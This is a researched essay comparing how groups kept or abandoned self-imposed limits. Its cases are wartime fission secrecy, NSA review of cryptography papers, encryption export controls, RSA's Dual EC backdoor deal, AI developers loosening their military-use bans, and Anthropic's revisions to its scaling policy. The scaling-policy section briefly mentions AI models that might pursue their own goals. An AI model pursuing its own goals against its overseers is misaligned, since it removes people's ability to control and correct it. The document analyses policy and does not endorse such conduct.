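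After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while Americans mostly kept publishing. Szilard held back one of his own papers and asked the US government's uranium committee to act. He also suggested paying young physicists extra, because they needed publications to build their reputations. In April 1940 an admiral told him that the scientists could censor themselves if they wished.

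Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, organised the review of nuclear physics papers through the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. From June, journal editors sent him papers they were unsure about publishing, and his committee circulated them and advised which to withhold. Breit told authors that he expected to publish their papers eventually, with the original dates. Smyth calls the arrangement purely voluntary and very successful, and says it still nominally existed in June 1945.

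The biggest change since 1939 was the war. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The plan was also easier to follow because the organisers worked through a few editors and promised authors credit, and because no French rival was left to publish first. The later years are weaker evidence of voluntary restraint, because most American physicists had joined war work by then and had few papers to submit.

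The secrecy may have mattered a great deal. In spring 1940 Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for slowing neutrons down in a reactor. Pegram persuaded Fermi not to publish. German scientists measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on it and turned to scarce heavy water. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though a correct figure for carbon would have removed only one of the German project's obstacles.

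### Reviewing cryptography papers before publication

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts and deciphers foreign communications and protects American ones. Until the 1970s it had little competition in cryptography at home. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. The following year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised a practical version, known as RSA. Its security depends on how hard it is to factor the product of two large prime numbers.

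In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the IEEE, an engineers' association, sent it a letter warning that publishing or presenting cryptography papers might break arms export law. *Science* magazine soon discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own, and a Senate committee agreed.

The letter worried people. On the advice of university lawyers, Rivest stopped mailing out copies of the RSA paper for a while, according to Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*. Two of Hellman's students were due to speak at an IEEE symposium that October. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) reports that Stanford's lawyer promised to defend Hellman in court but said the university couldn't pay a fine or go to jail for him. The students stood silently on stage while Hellman presented their work, and the government took no action.

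The US government used its power over patents to restrict cryptography. Under a 1951 law, the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret or face up to two years in prison. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted both orders in 1978.

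Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director the same month as Meyer's letter, first sought a law restricting cryptography research, but it had no chance in Congress. The Justice Department had also advised that the arms export rules were unconstitutional where they required researchers to get permission before disclosing their own ideas. Inman then turned to persuasion, and a group of academics and the NSA's lawyer met to look for a compromise.

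*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the voluntary trial that the group proposed in 1981. Authors would send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal, and the agency would promptly suggest any cuts or delays. If the author objected, a panel of five could review the case, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The author could still ignore the result. Davida, the only member of the group to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

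By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It saw a security problem in two, and resolved both with the authors. Researchers therefore gave up little by taking part, which probably explains much of the cooperation. The field was also small. A few dozen researchers published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, and the scheme had no way to deal with an author who refused to take part.

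Voluntary review lasted about a decade. Inman told Stanford Magazine that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. Such a review is much harder to run when banks and software companies employ their own cryptographers than when it covers a few dozen colleagues who tolerate it.

The NSA also influenced the design of civilian cryptography. In the 1970s, while IBM was designing an encryption standard for government and business, the agency asked it to shorten the secret key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. In 1979 Inman publicly denied that the NSA had tampered with the standard to weaken it, but declassified documents later revealed the negotiation.

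### Encryption as a munition

US law treated encryption as a munition, so a company needed a government licence to sell it abroad. The rules covered technical information as well as products. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that the government had applied them even to open scientific meetings inside the United States, because foreigners might attend.

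Americans could use any encryption they liked in the United States, but a software company with customers worldwide had to make a second, weaker version for export or sell the weaker one to everybody. From 1992 the government quickly approved exports of mass-market software with keys of at most 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a 128-bit version domestically and a 40-bit version abroad.

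A key is a string of zeros and ones. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker with no better method has to try. The table shows how long a machine that tries a billion keys a second would take to try them all. On average, it would find the right key in half that time.

| Key length | Possible keys | Compared with 40 bits | Time to try them all |
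| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1 | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 65,536 times as many | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ times as many | 1.1 × 10²² years |

In 1995 a French researcher used idle computers to break a message encrypted with the 40-bit version of Netscape's browser in eight days. Three years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. No improvement in hardware of that kind would have made it practical to break a 128-bit key.

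The government had serious reasons for the controls. Wallerstein explains that the NSA feared foreign governments would adopt ciphers it couldn't break, or notice weaknesses in the ones they already had. Police also relied on wiretaps, which strong encryption would make useless. Diffie and Landau write in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that these agencies expected commercial cryptography to deprive them of sources.

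Inman later said this had happened more slowly than he expected, because few people outside governments wanted encryption: "You had a supply but no demand for it." Hellman added that people who did use strong encryption often made mistakes that left their messages readable. The harm was therefore smaller than the NSA had feared, at least for some years. But this may be partly because the export rules kept strong encryption out of ordinary products, so Inman's account doesn't show that the rules were unnecessary.

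The Clinton administration first tried to allow strong encryption while preserving the government's ability to decrypt it. On 16 April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, which the government would split between two agencies. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and decrypt a call. The White House called it "a voluntary program" (USACM 1994), but opponents suspected that it would become compulsory. They also argued that foreigners would avoid American products with built-in access for the US government. Few customers bought Clipper devices, and the administration relied on export controls instead.

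In April 1996 a federal judge in California ruled in favour of Daniel Bernstein, who had learned as a graduate student that he needed an arms export licence to publish an encryption program. She held that the Constitution protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read, as speech. In May the National Research Council's committee recommended gradually relaxing the controls but not abolishing them, starting with easy export of 56-bit products. In November President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, which regulates ordinary dual-use goods. Companies could now export 56-bit products if they promised that by the end of 1998 they would build in a way for the authorities to recover keys.

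The government soon dropped that condition for 56-bit products. Under rules issued on 14 January 2000, companies could export most commercial encryption of any key length after a technical review and release open-source encryption with few formalities. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, describe the rules as the outcome of a long struggle between the computer industry and the government, which the industry believed it had won.

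### Why the government gave way

Lost sales were probably the main reason the US relaxed its limits on encryption exports. Companies had campaigned against the limits for years, and RSA Data Security set up an Australian division to ship products its US parent couldn't. American companies were losing business while foreigners could still get strong encryption. By 1999 the campaign had strong support in Congress. Schneier reports in *The 1999 Crypto Year-in-Review* that Senator John McCain, previously an opponent, introduced a bill to free exports of encryption with keys of up to 64 bits. It also allowed exports of stronger products to online merchants, large public companies and allied governments, which appear to have been the industry's best customers. The prospect of such a law gave the administration good reason to write its own rules first.

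The Bernstein case is harder to assess. *On 40-bit encryption* (Reinhold, 2014) quotes a message in which Sandy Harris calls it the main reason for the relaxation and says the government moved the controls to the Commerce Department after Bernstein had won on appeal. But the move came in 1996, and the appeal ruling in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, and the new rules came out before the rehearing. In 1996, another judge had sided with the government in the case of an engineer whom officials allowed to export a book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code.

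Bernstein's case also concerned published source code, while most of the industry's money came from finished products. The case explains well why the government treated open-source software generously in 2000, since that software earned exporters little but was where the government was most likely to lose in court. It doesn't explain why Netscape could sell 128-bit browsers abroad.

Foreign products weakened the argument for the controls. A March 1994 study counted 1,952 encryption products from 33 countries. The count did not measure their quality or sales, and Inman's remark about demand suggests that many sold poorly. But the foreign products made it difficult to argue that a foreign government or criminal would go without encryption if an American company refused to sell it. They also made claims of lost sales more believable, because a customer who wanted keys longer than 40 bits could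 buy from a foreign company.

Some effects of the export controls outlasted them. The rules had also limited RSA keys to 512 bits (these need to be much longer than ordinary keys, because factoring a number is easier than trying every possible key). Many websites kept supporting the weak export versions long after they had any reason to. According to course slides from UC San Diego, 10 to 25 percent of popular sites were still vulnerable, and by 2015 anyone could break a 512-bit key in a few hours for $75.

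The export limits on cryptography differ from AI refusals in an important way, because a state imposed them on companies that wanted to sell something stronger, whereas AI developers set most of their published restrictions themselves. The US government did also issue an export directive on AI models in 2026. An AI developer can adjust a classifier that customers complain about without asking anyone, while Netscape could only lobby Washington when customers complained about 40-bit keys. The eight years between the 40-bit rule and its repeal are therefore weak evidence of how long a company would keep a limit of its own.

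### RSA's contract with the NSA

RSA's later conduct is a closer parallel, because the company was free to choose what it sold. In the 1990s it had led the public campaign against Clipper. Menn (2013), in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, reported for Reuters that RSA had accepted $10 million from the NSA in return for making a flawed formula the default way of generating random numbers in BSafe, a toolkit that other companies used to build security into their products. Menn cited two unnamed sources familiar with the contract.

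Software makes secret keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Dual Elliptic Curve, a formula for generating these numbers, starts from a secret number *s* and uses two fixed points on a curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step it multiplies *s* by *Q* to produce the output, and by *P* to produce the next secret number. Anyone who knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ* can recover *sQ* from an output after some guesswork, then multiply it by *d* to get *sP*. This gives them the next secret number and everything the generator will produce afterwards. The NSA developed the formula internally, so it could have chosen *d* first and calculated the points from it.

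The fuller text of the Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News suggests why RSA agreed. The NSA's payment equaled more than a third of the $27.5 million that the division selling BSafe and similar tools brought in during 2005, though only about 3 percent of RSA's total revenue. Many of the engineers who had fought the NSA had left. Former employees said business leaders had handled the deal without the technical staff who might have objected. Several also said government officials had misled RSA by presenting the formula as an advance in security.

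RSA categorically denied entering a secret contract to use a random number generator it knew to be flawed. It said it had chosen the generator in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption, and that customers could always select another. RSA said that when doubts arose in 2007, it relied on NIST, the government standards institute that had approved the generator. It told customers to stop using the generator in September 2013, when NIST advised against it. RSA's chairman said in a February 2014 speech that the company's work with the NSA had been on the public record for nearly a decade, according to ASIS International's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014).

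In its statement, RSA denies that it meant to weaken its products, but it doesn't deny taking the money. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, accepts in an analysis that RSA probably didn't know of the flaw when it signed. It is harder to explain why RSA did nothing in 2007, when researchers showed publicly that the formula could contain a back door. NIST's approval explains why RSA kept the formula as an option, but not why RSA kept it as the default, since NIST had recommended no default and other major suppliers had not made the same choice.

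RSA still publicly supported strong encryption, and its statements gave customers no reason to check which random number generator BSafe used. Experts could see the generator's weakness from 2007, but the public learned about the payment only after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents that led reporters to investigate the generator.

A second supplier may have given in to similar pressure. In 2021 Bloomberg reported that, according to employees of the network equipment maker Juniper, the Pentagon had tied some contracts to the use of the same formula. Juniper added it to satisfy a large customer, despite some engineers' concerns. The Pentagon declined to discuss the matter. In 2012, according to people involved in Juniper's investigation, hackers linked to the Chinese government altered the formula in Juniper's products so they could decrypt its customers' traffic themselves.

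## How have technology companies changed their bans on military and surveillance use?

Between January 2024 and February 2025, four AI developers loosened their published limits on military or intelligence work. OpenAI and Google rewrote their bans, while Meta and Anthropic kept their general rules and made exceptions for government customers. The table compares the wording. Google's old text comes from its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) and its new text from its February 2025 blog post *Responsible AI*. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) quotes both of OpenAI's versions, NDTV quotes Meta's ban, and Anthropic's exception comes from its own announcement.

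| Developer | Date of change | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 10 January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | No using the service "to harm yourself or others", for example to "develop or use weapons" |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | One usage policy for every customer | Selected agencies may use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis" |
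| Meta | 4 November 2024 | No use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, [and] espionage" | Same ban, with an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors |
| Google | 4 February 2025 | No weapons, and no "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" | Work should fit "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |

### Google after Project Maven

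Google adopted its ban after its staff objected to a contract. In September 2017 it had agreed to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It worked through another contractor, and neither side could publicise the deal without the other's consent. The news came out in March 2018. About a dozen employees resigned, and more than 4,000 signed a petition against the contract, according to The Star (2018).

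Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the Maven contract was worth "only" $9 million. But The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reports that Google's sales team expected $15 million at first and eventually $250 million a year. The team also linked Maven to a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion over ten years. One sales executive wrote that the Pentagon was speeding up Google's security certification, which she called "priceless".

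On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, said Google would let its Pentagon contract for Project Maven lapse the following March. Six days later Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons, surveillance that broke international norms, and technologies whose purpose contravened human rights. That October, Google stopped competing for the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications. Google therefore probably lost some business because of its principles, though it's hard to say how much, because it might not have won the cloud contract anyway.

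Google's ban on AI weapons was narrower than the petitioners wanted. They had asked the company to rule out "warfare technology" altogether, The Intercept (2019) reported. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said it would keep working with the military "in many other areas", including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to SpaceWar's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). In December 2022, with the ban still in place, Google won a share of another Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion between four companies.

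Google removed the ban on 4 February 2025. In its blog post, Google explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies now published their own principles, and that there was global competition for AI leadership. It did not mention that it had removed the list of forbidden applications. Senator Markey's office published a letter complaining that the closest the post came to mentioning the removal was a commitment to "pursue AI responsibly".

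Google says in the post that it will assess whether the benefits of specific work substantially outweigh the risks. The 2018 principles already included a similar test for most projects, along with a list of a few applications that Google would not pursue. The revision kept the test but dropped most of the fixed limits. Before 2025, a Google executive who wanted a weapons contract would have had to get the principles changed, but now the executive has to argue that the contract's benefits are large enough.

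The evidence that Google had a commercial motive for its 2025 revision is mostly timing. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) points out that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Maven emails show that Google's sales staff badly wanted such work in 2017, but no comparable documents have come out about why the company rewrote its principles in 2025.

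Google's staff had less influence by April 2026, when the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. Around a thousand people signed a letter of protest, but Google went ahead. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former employee who had resigned over Maven gave several reasons for the loss of influence, including that layoffs had weakened workers' position and that, after Maven, Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists people had used to organise.

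Google still turns down some weapons work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The public learned of the withdrawal two months later, from a Bloomberg report. Google has no published commitment against such work that outsiders could cite if a later review approved it.

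### OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic

OpenAI dropped the words "military and warfare" from its policies without announcing the deletion. In its changelog for that day, it said only that the policies were now "clearer" and gave more guidance for each service. When The Intercept asked about the deletion, a spokesperson first said that broad principles were easier to remember. In a later statement, OpenAI said it also wanted to pursue national security work that fitted its mission. It was already helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, develop tools for securing open-source software. Army Technology quotes the company as saying it "was not clear" whether the old policy allowed this.

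OpenAI itself said the new wording was meant to make room for defence work, so the evidence about its motive goes beyond timing. This evidence doesn't show that money was the main reason. Software that protects hospitals and power stations from hackers is worth building, whoever pays for it. But if OpenAI had only wanted to work on defensive software, it could have added an exception instead of deleting the whole ban. Palazzolo noted at once, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, that the deletion could open up the lucrative defence market.

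OpenAI's first big defence partnership came eleven months later, in December 2024, when it joined Anduril, which makes military drones and other weapons, to work on defences against drones. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reports that the companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data so the models could help "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats". According to Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* (2024), the companies did not disclose the financial terms. The project aimed to protect people from unmanned aircraft, which arguably satisfies a ban on harming others. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, had warned The Intercept about this kind of reading in January, saying that a ban on "weapons" alone would let OpenAI support the command systems around a weapon while denying any involvement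 with the weapon itself.

OpenAI has since been more open about what it permits. The principles it introduced in July 2026, in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships*, do not rule out offensive military operations, and they allow work on targeting subject to "heightened scrutiny". They exclude systems that remove appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but people need not approve each action if they decide the conditions, such as the type of target, the area and the length of time. In two and a half years, OpenAI went from forbidding all military use to reviewing it case by case.

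Meta's exception is different because anyone can download and copy its Llama models for free, so sales to the Pentagon were not the obvious motive. Meta was working with contractors including Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen, Palantir and Anduril, according to Deccan Herald. BOOM's *Meta Grants US Government Access to Llama AI, Contradicting Policy* says that the exception reportedly extended to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and that it came three days after Reuters reported that China had adapted Llama for military use.

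That report was awkward for Meta because it gave an argument to people who wanted limits on freely downloadable models, and it showed that Meta's ban could not stop a foreign army that already had a copy. Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, saw the exception partly as an attempt to influence the debate over those limits. The title of the company's own announcement, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, supports this reading. There is therefore some evidence beyond timing that Meta was protecting its business strategy, but little sign that it acted for the sake of a particular contract. A contract came later, in May 2025, when Meta and Anduril announced that they would build headsets for soldiers.

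Anthropic made the narrowest change. Its June 2024 exceptions let selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, for example to combat human trafficking, uncover covert influence campaigns or give early warning of military action. Those agencies were still bound by the rules against disinformation, censorship, malicious hacking and weapons design. The exceptions were public, at least in outline, before Anthropic signed its larger defence deals, but the contracts remained private.

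Anthropic openly linked its exceptions to sales. It announced them alongside plans to sell Claude through Amazon's government marketplaces, and said it was adapting its contracts to governments' needs. In November 2024, Anthropic and the data company Palantir said they would work with Amazon to sell Claude to defence and intelligence agencies, according to Military Times (2024). In June 2025, Anthropic introduced models for classified work and said they refused less often when given classified material. The Washington Times (2025) reports that agencies were already using them, and that Anthropic expected the work to include "operational support" as well as analysis.

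The evidence so far is mixed on whether Anthropic's narrow exception will lead to others, as its critics might expect. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), dated 16 March, still gives foreign intelligence analysis as its example, and earlier that year the company refused the Pentagon's demand that it allow any lawful use. But the public cannot see how often Anthropic has used its general power to tailor restrictions for governments.

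### The argument from democracy

All four developers have appealed to democracy when defending military or intelligence work. Google's 2025 post says that "democracies should lead in AI development". When Meta announced its exception, its head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, spoke of America's "democratic values", as quoted in PhoneArena's *Meta is letting the US military access its AI models*. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve military superiority. OpenAI argues in its principles that authoritarian states will use powerful AI whatever American companies do, so the balance of power may shift against democracies that go without it. OpenAI also argues that a small group of private actors should not decide how governments use AI, because companies, unlike elected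 governments, don't answer to voters.

The first part of this is hard to dismiss, especially after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which gave many people a reason unrelated to sales to rethink their views on weapons. But it supports supplying democratic armies in general and doesn't explain why Google had to drop its promise about surveillance. The old wording ruled out only surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and a democracy can presumably defend itself without that. Google had also sold cloud services to the Pentagon for years while the promise was in place.

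Critics of the second part reply that the law doesn't restrain governments enough. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, told The Intercept that OpenAI's 2024 rewrite put legality ahead of safety, since armies can lawfully do much that the old policy forbade. She expected language models' errors and biases to lead to more civilian casualties. A company that promises only to follow the law would also let US agencies use its AI to analyse people's data bought from brokers. Legal experts told Nolan that this is lawful and could in practice amount to mass surveillance.

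Voters also can't easily hold a government to account for something they can't see. A Google researcher told Nolan that many of the company's staff didn't know about its classified contract. OpenAI accepts part of this objection. It says in its principles that existing oversight may not anticipate every risk, and it promises to help auditors, courts and lawmakers understand the technology. The company still excludes mass domestic surveillance, so it does not leave every decision to governments.

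Neither side offers a fully democratic solution. A company's ban is no more accountable to voters than a secret contract, and the company can delete it, as Google did. But as long as the law permits uses that the public would object to, people can see from a published ban which uses the company has refused to support, and can more easily notice when the company changes its policy.

### Facial recognition and the police

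In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three companies limited their sales of facial recognition over four days. IBM told Congress that it would no longer offer "general purpose" facial recognition software. Its chief executive wrote that the company opposed using such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling (Washington Examiner, *Tech giants back off from providing facial recognition to police*). Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition software for one year, hoping to give Congress time to pass rules (Fortune, 2020). Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*).

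These limits cost the companies little revenue. The Nation Thailand's *Black Lives Matter could change facial recognition forever* (2020) points out that none of the three was a major supplier of facial recognition to police. The Hustle's *Big Tech is social distancing from facial recognition, sort of* cites the Associated Press's view that IBM's decision was unlikely to affect its profits. The timing and low cost suggest that the companies gained good publicity while the public was angry with the police, but no internal documents show what they were thinking.

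The wording also left gaps. AI Business asked IBM what "general purpose" meant and whether it would still do custom work for police, but IBM did not reply. A partial answer came in August 2023, when The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with the British government to develop a biometrics system that would let police and immigration officials match faces as well as fingerprints. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 commitment because the system was not general-purpose and could not be used for mass surveillance. That is a fair reading of the letter's words, but most people who read in 2020 that IBM was leaving facial recognition would not have expected it to build a face-matching system for the police three years later. The contract is also better evidence of a commercial motive than timing would be, because it shows what IBM earned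 by reading its promise narrowly.

In May 2021 Amazon indefinitely extended its one-year pause on police use of its facial recognition, although Congress had passed no law. In January 2024 FedScoop reported that the FBI had listed a project using Rekognition among its AI work. The listing described searching images for weapons, explosives and nudity, so it doesn't show that the FBI was matching faces. But it does show why Amazon's wording matters, because a pause on use by "police" might not cover other law enforcement agencies, as AI Business noted in 2020.

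Microsoft kept its limit after the protests ended and later broadened it. In 2022 it began requiring customers to apply for access to its facial recognition tools. In May 2024 it also barred US police departments from using its version of OpenAI's models for facial recognition. Microsoft probably gave up little by adding these restrictions.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft's withdrawal of some services from a unit of the Israeli defence ministry in 2025 is the clearest recent case of a company enforcing a surveillance ban against a paying customer. On 6 August, The Guardian, working with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store and analyse recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. According to Amnesty International, these included millions of civilian calls from Gaza and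 the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The company announced a review on 15 August, and on 25 September its president, Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that it had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to the ministry unit.

Microsoft did not discover this by itself. In May 2025 it had said that an earlier review found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. In September it relied on its own business records and did not read the customer's data, which its privacy commitments protect. Those records supported parts of The Guardian's account by showing how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. A cloud company can see how much a customer stores but often not what, so enforcing its surveillance ban depends heavily on journalists and their sources.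 Pressure from staff probably mattered too. eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report* notes that employees and activists had spoken out against the company's work with the Israeli military.

Microsoft has not said how much revenue it gave up. The Associated Press reported earlier in 2025 that the company's three-year contract with the whole Israeli defence ministry, which began in 2021, was worth $133 million. That is about $44 million a year, or less than 0.02 percent of Microsoft's annual revenue. The company cut off only some services to one unit. Its cybersecurity work for Israel continued, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025), and Amnesty notes that it still supplied the ministry with other products. Microsoft had a commercial reason to keep the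 services running, but that pressure was weak compared with the bad publicity.

Unit 8200 may not have lost much when Microsoft stopped providing the service. JNS cites The Guardian's report that the unit quickly moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch servers, reportedly to Amazon's cloud. Israeli officials quoted by Lawfare said the unit had expected the cut-off and backed everything up beforehand. Microsoft's ban could not stop the surveillance if another cloud company was willing to host the data.

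## What became of promises to pause or hold back dangerous models?

A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models if safeguards aren't ready. It could keep a developer's best product off the market while rivals sell theirs, whereas a ban on military or surveillance work loses a developer some customers. Anthropic made the best-known pause commitment in 2023 and withdrew most of it in February 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both held models back later that year. No published rule required this in two of the three cases.

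### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to protect it with matching safeguards against misuse and theft. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

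The table shows how the promise changed. The later wording comes from versions 2.2 (2025), 3.0 (2026) and 3.4 (2026) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.4 was still the latest in mid-November.

| Version | In force from | Promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Pause if safeguards for the next level aren't ready |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels" |
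| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors; of its wider safety recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | As in 3.0, but Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too |

Anthropic published version 3.0 in the same week as a Pentagon deadline in a separate dispute over military use of Claude. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include keeping its existing classifiers and access controls against chemical and biological weapons, or replacing them with protections at least as strong.

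The industry recommendations are more demanding. They say that at the higher biology level, a developer should have a strong argument that even a well-funded group would be unlikely to get dangerous help by tricking the model or stealing it. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised to reduce its own risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did.

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. One was that capability tests had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that developers have more powerful models by the time the results are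 in.

Anthropic also blamed the political climate, in which governments had come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety rules. In 2023 it had hoped that reaching a dangerous threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act. Finally, it said one company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model is "currently not possible".

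Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

The expected cost of safeguards explains why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause better than ambiguous tests do. The old policy had coped with ambiguous tests, because Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic wrote that it had introduced its 2025 safeguards "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but that this might not remain true at higher levels. A promise to pause matters most when the safeguards are very expensive or impossible, and Anthropic withdrew the promise when it began to expect that situation.

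The timing fits this explanation. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accused Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. He argued that this made it harder to trust Anthropic, and harder for AI companies and governments to coordinate. In a second post, thezvi called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". But he also thanked Anthropic for announcing in advance that it was not going to keep its promises.

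*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, appeared on the day of the announcement. According to the post, Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was making commitments it couldn't later drop.

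Anthropic seems to have complied with its policy as written. It changed the text publicly, apparently before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its promise. This was better for outsiders than a quiet breach because critics could object at once, whereas RSA's customers didn't know for years that the company had taken the NSA's money. But the old promise guaranteed little if Anthropic could drop it whenever rivals didn't follow, because that is when it would be hardest to keep.

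### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Version 3.0 kept a narrower promise to delay, in an appendix on competitors. The promise covers only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. It wouldn't cover a model that was dangerous only because it could design viruses or break into networks.

Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations:

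- Anthropic has the model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

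If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

Suppose Anthropic and two other developers are level, and one of the others is careless. Anthropic has not promised to wait in this case, because it has no lead and not all its competitors are careful. Yet this is probably one of the most dangerous situations. The gap in the promise follows from Anthropic's argument that pausing alone could make things worse, but it means that one careless rival can release Anthropic from its promise. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

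In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. A company can pause without a policy that permits it, though the clarification is a useful reminder to staff.

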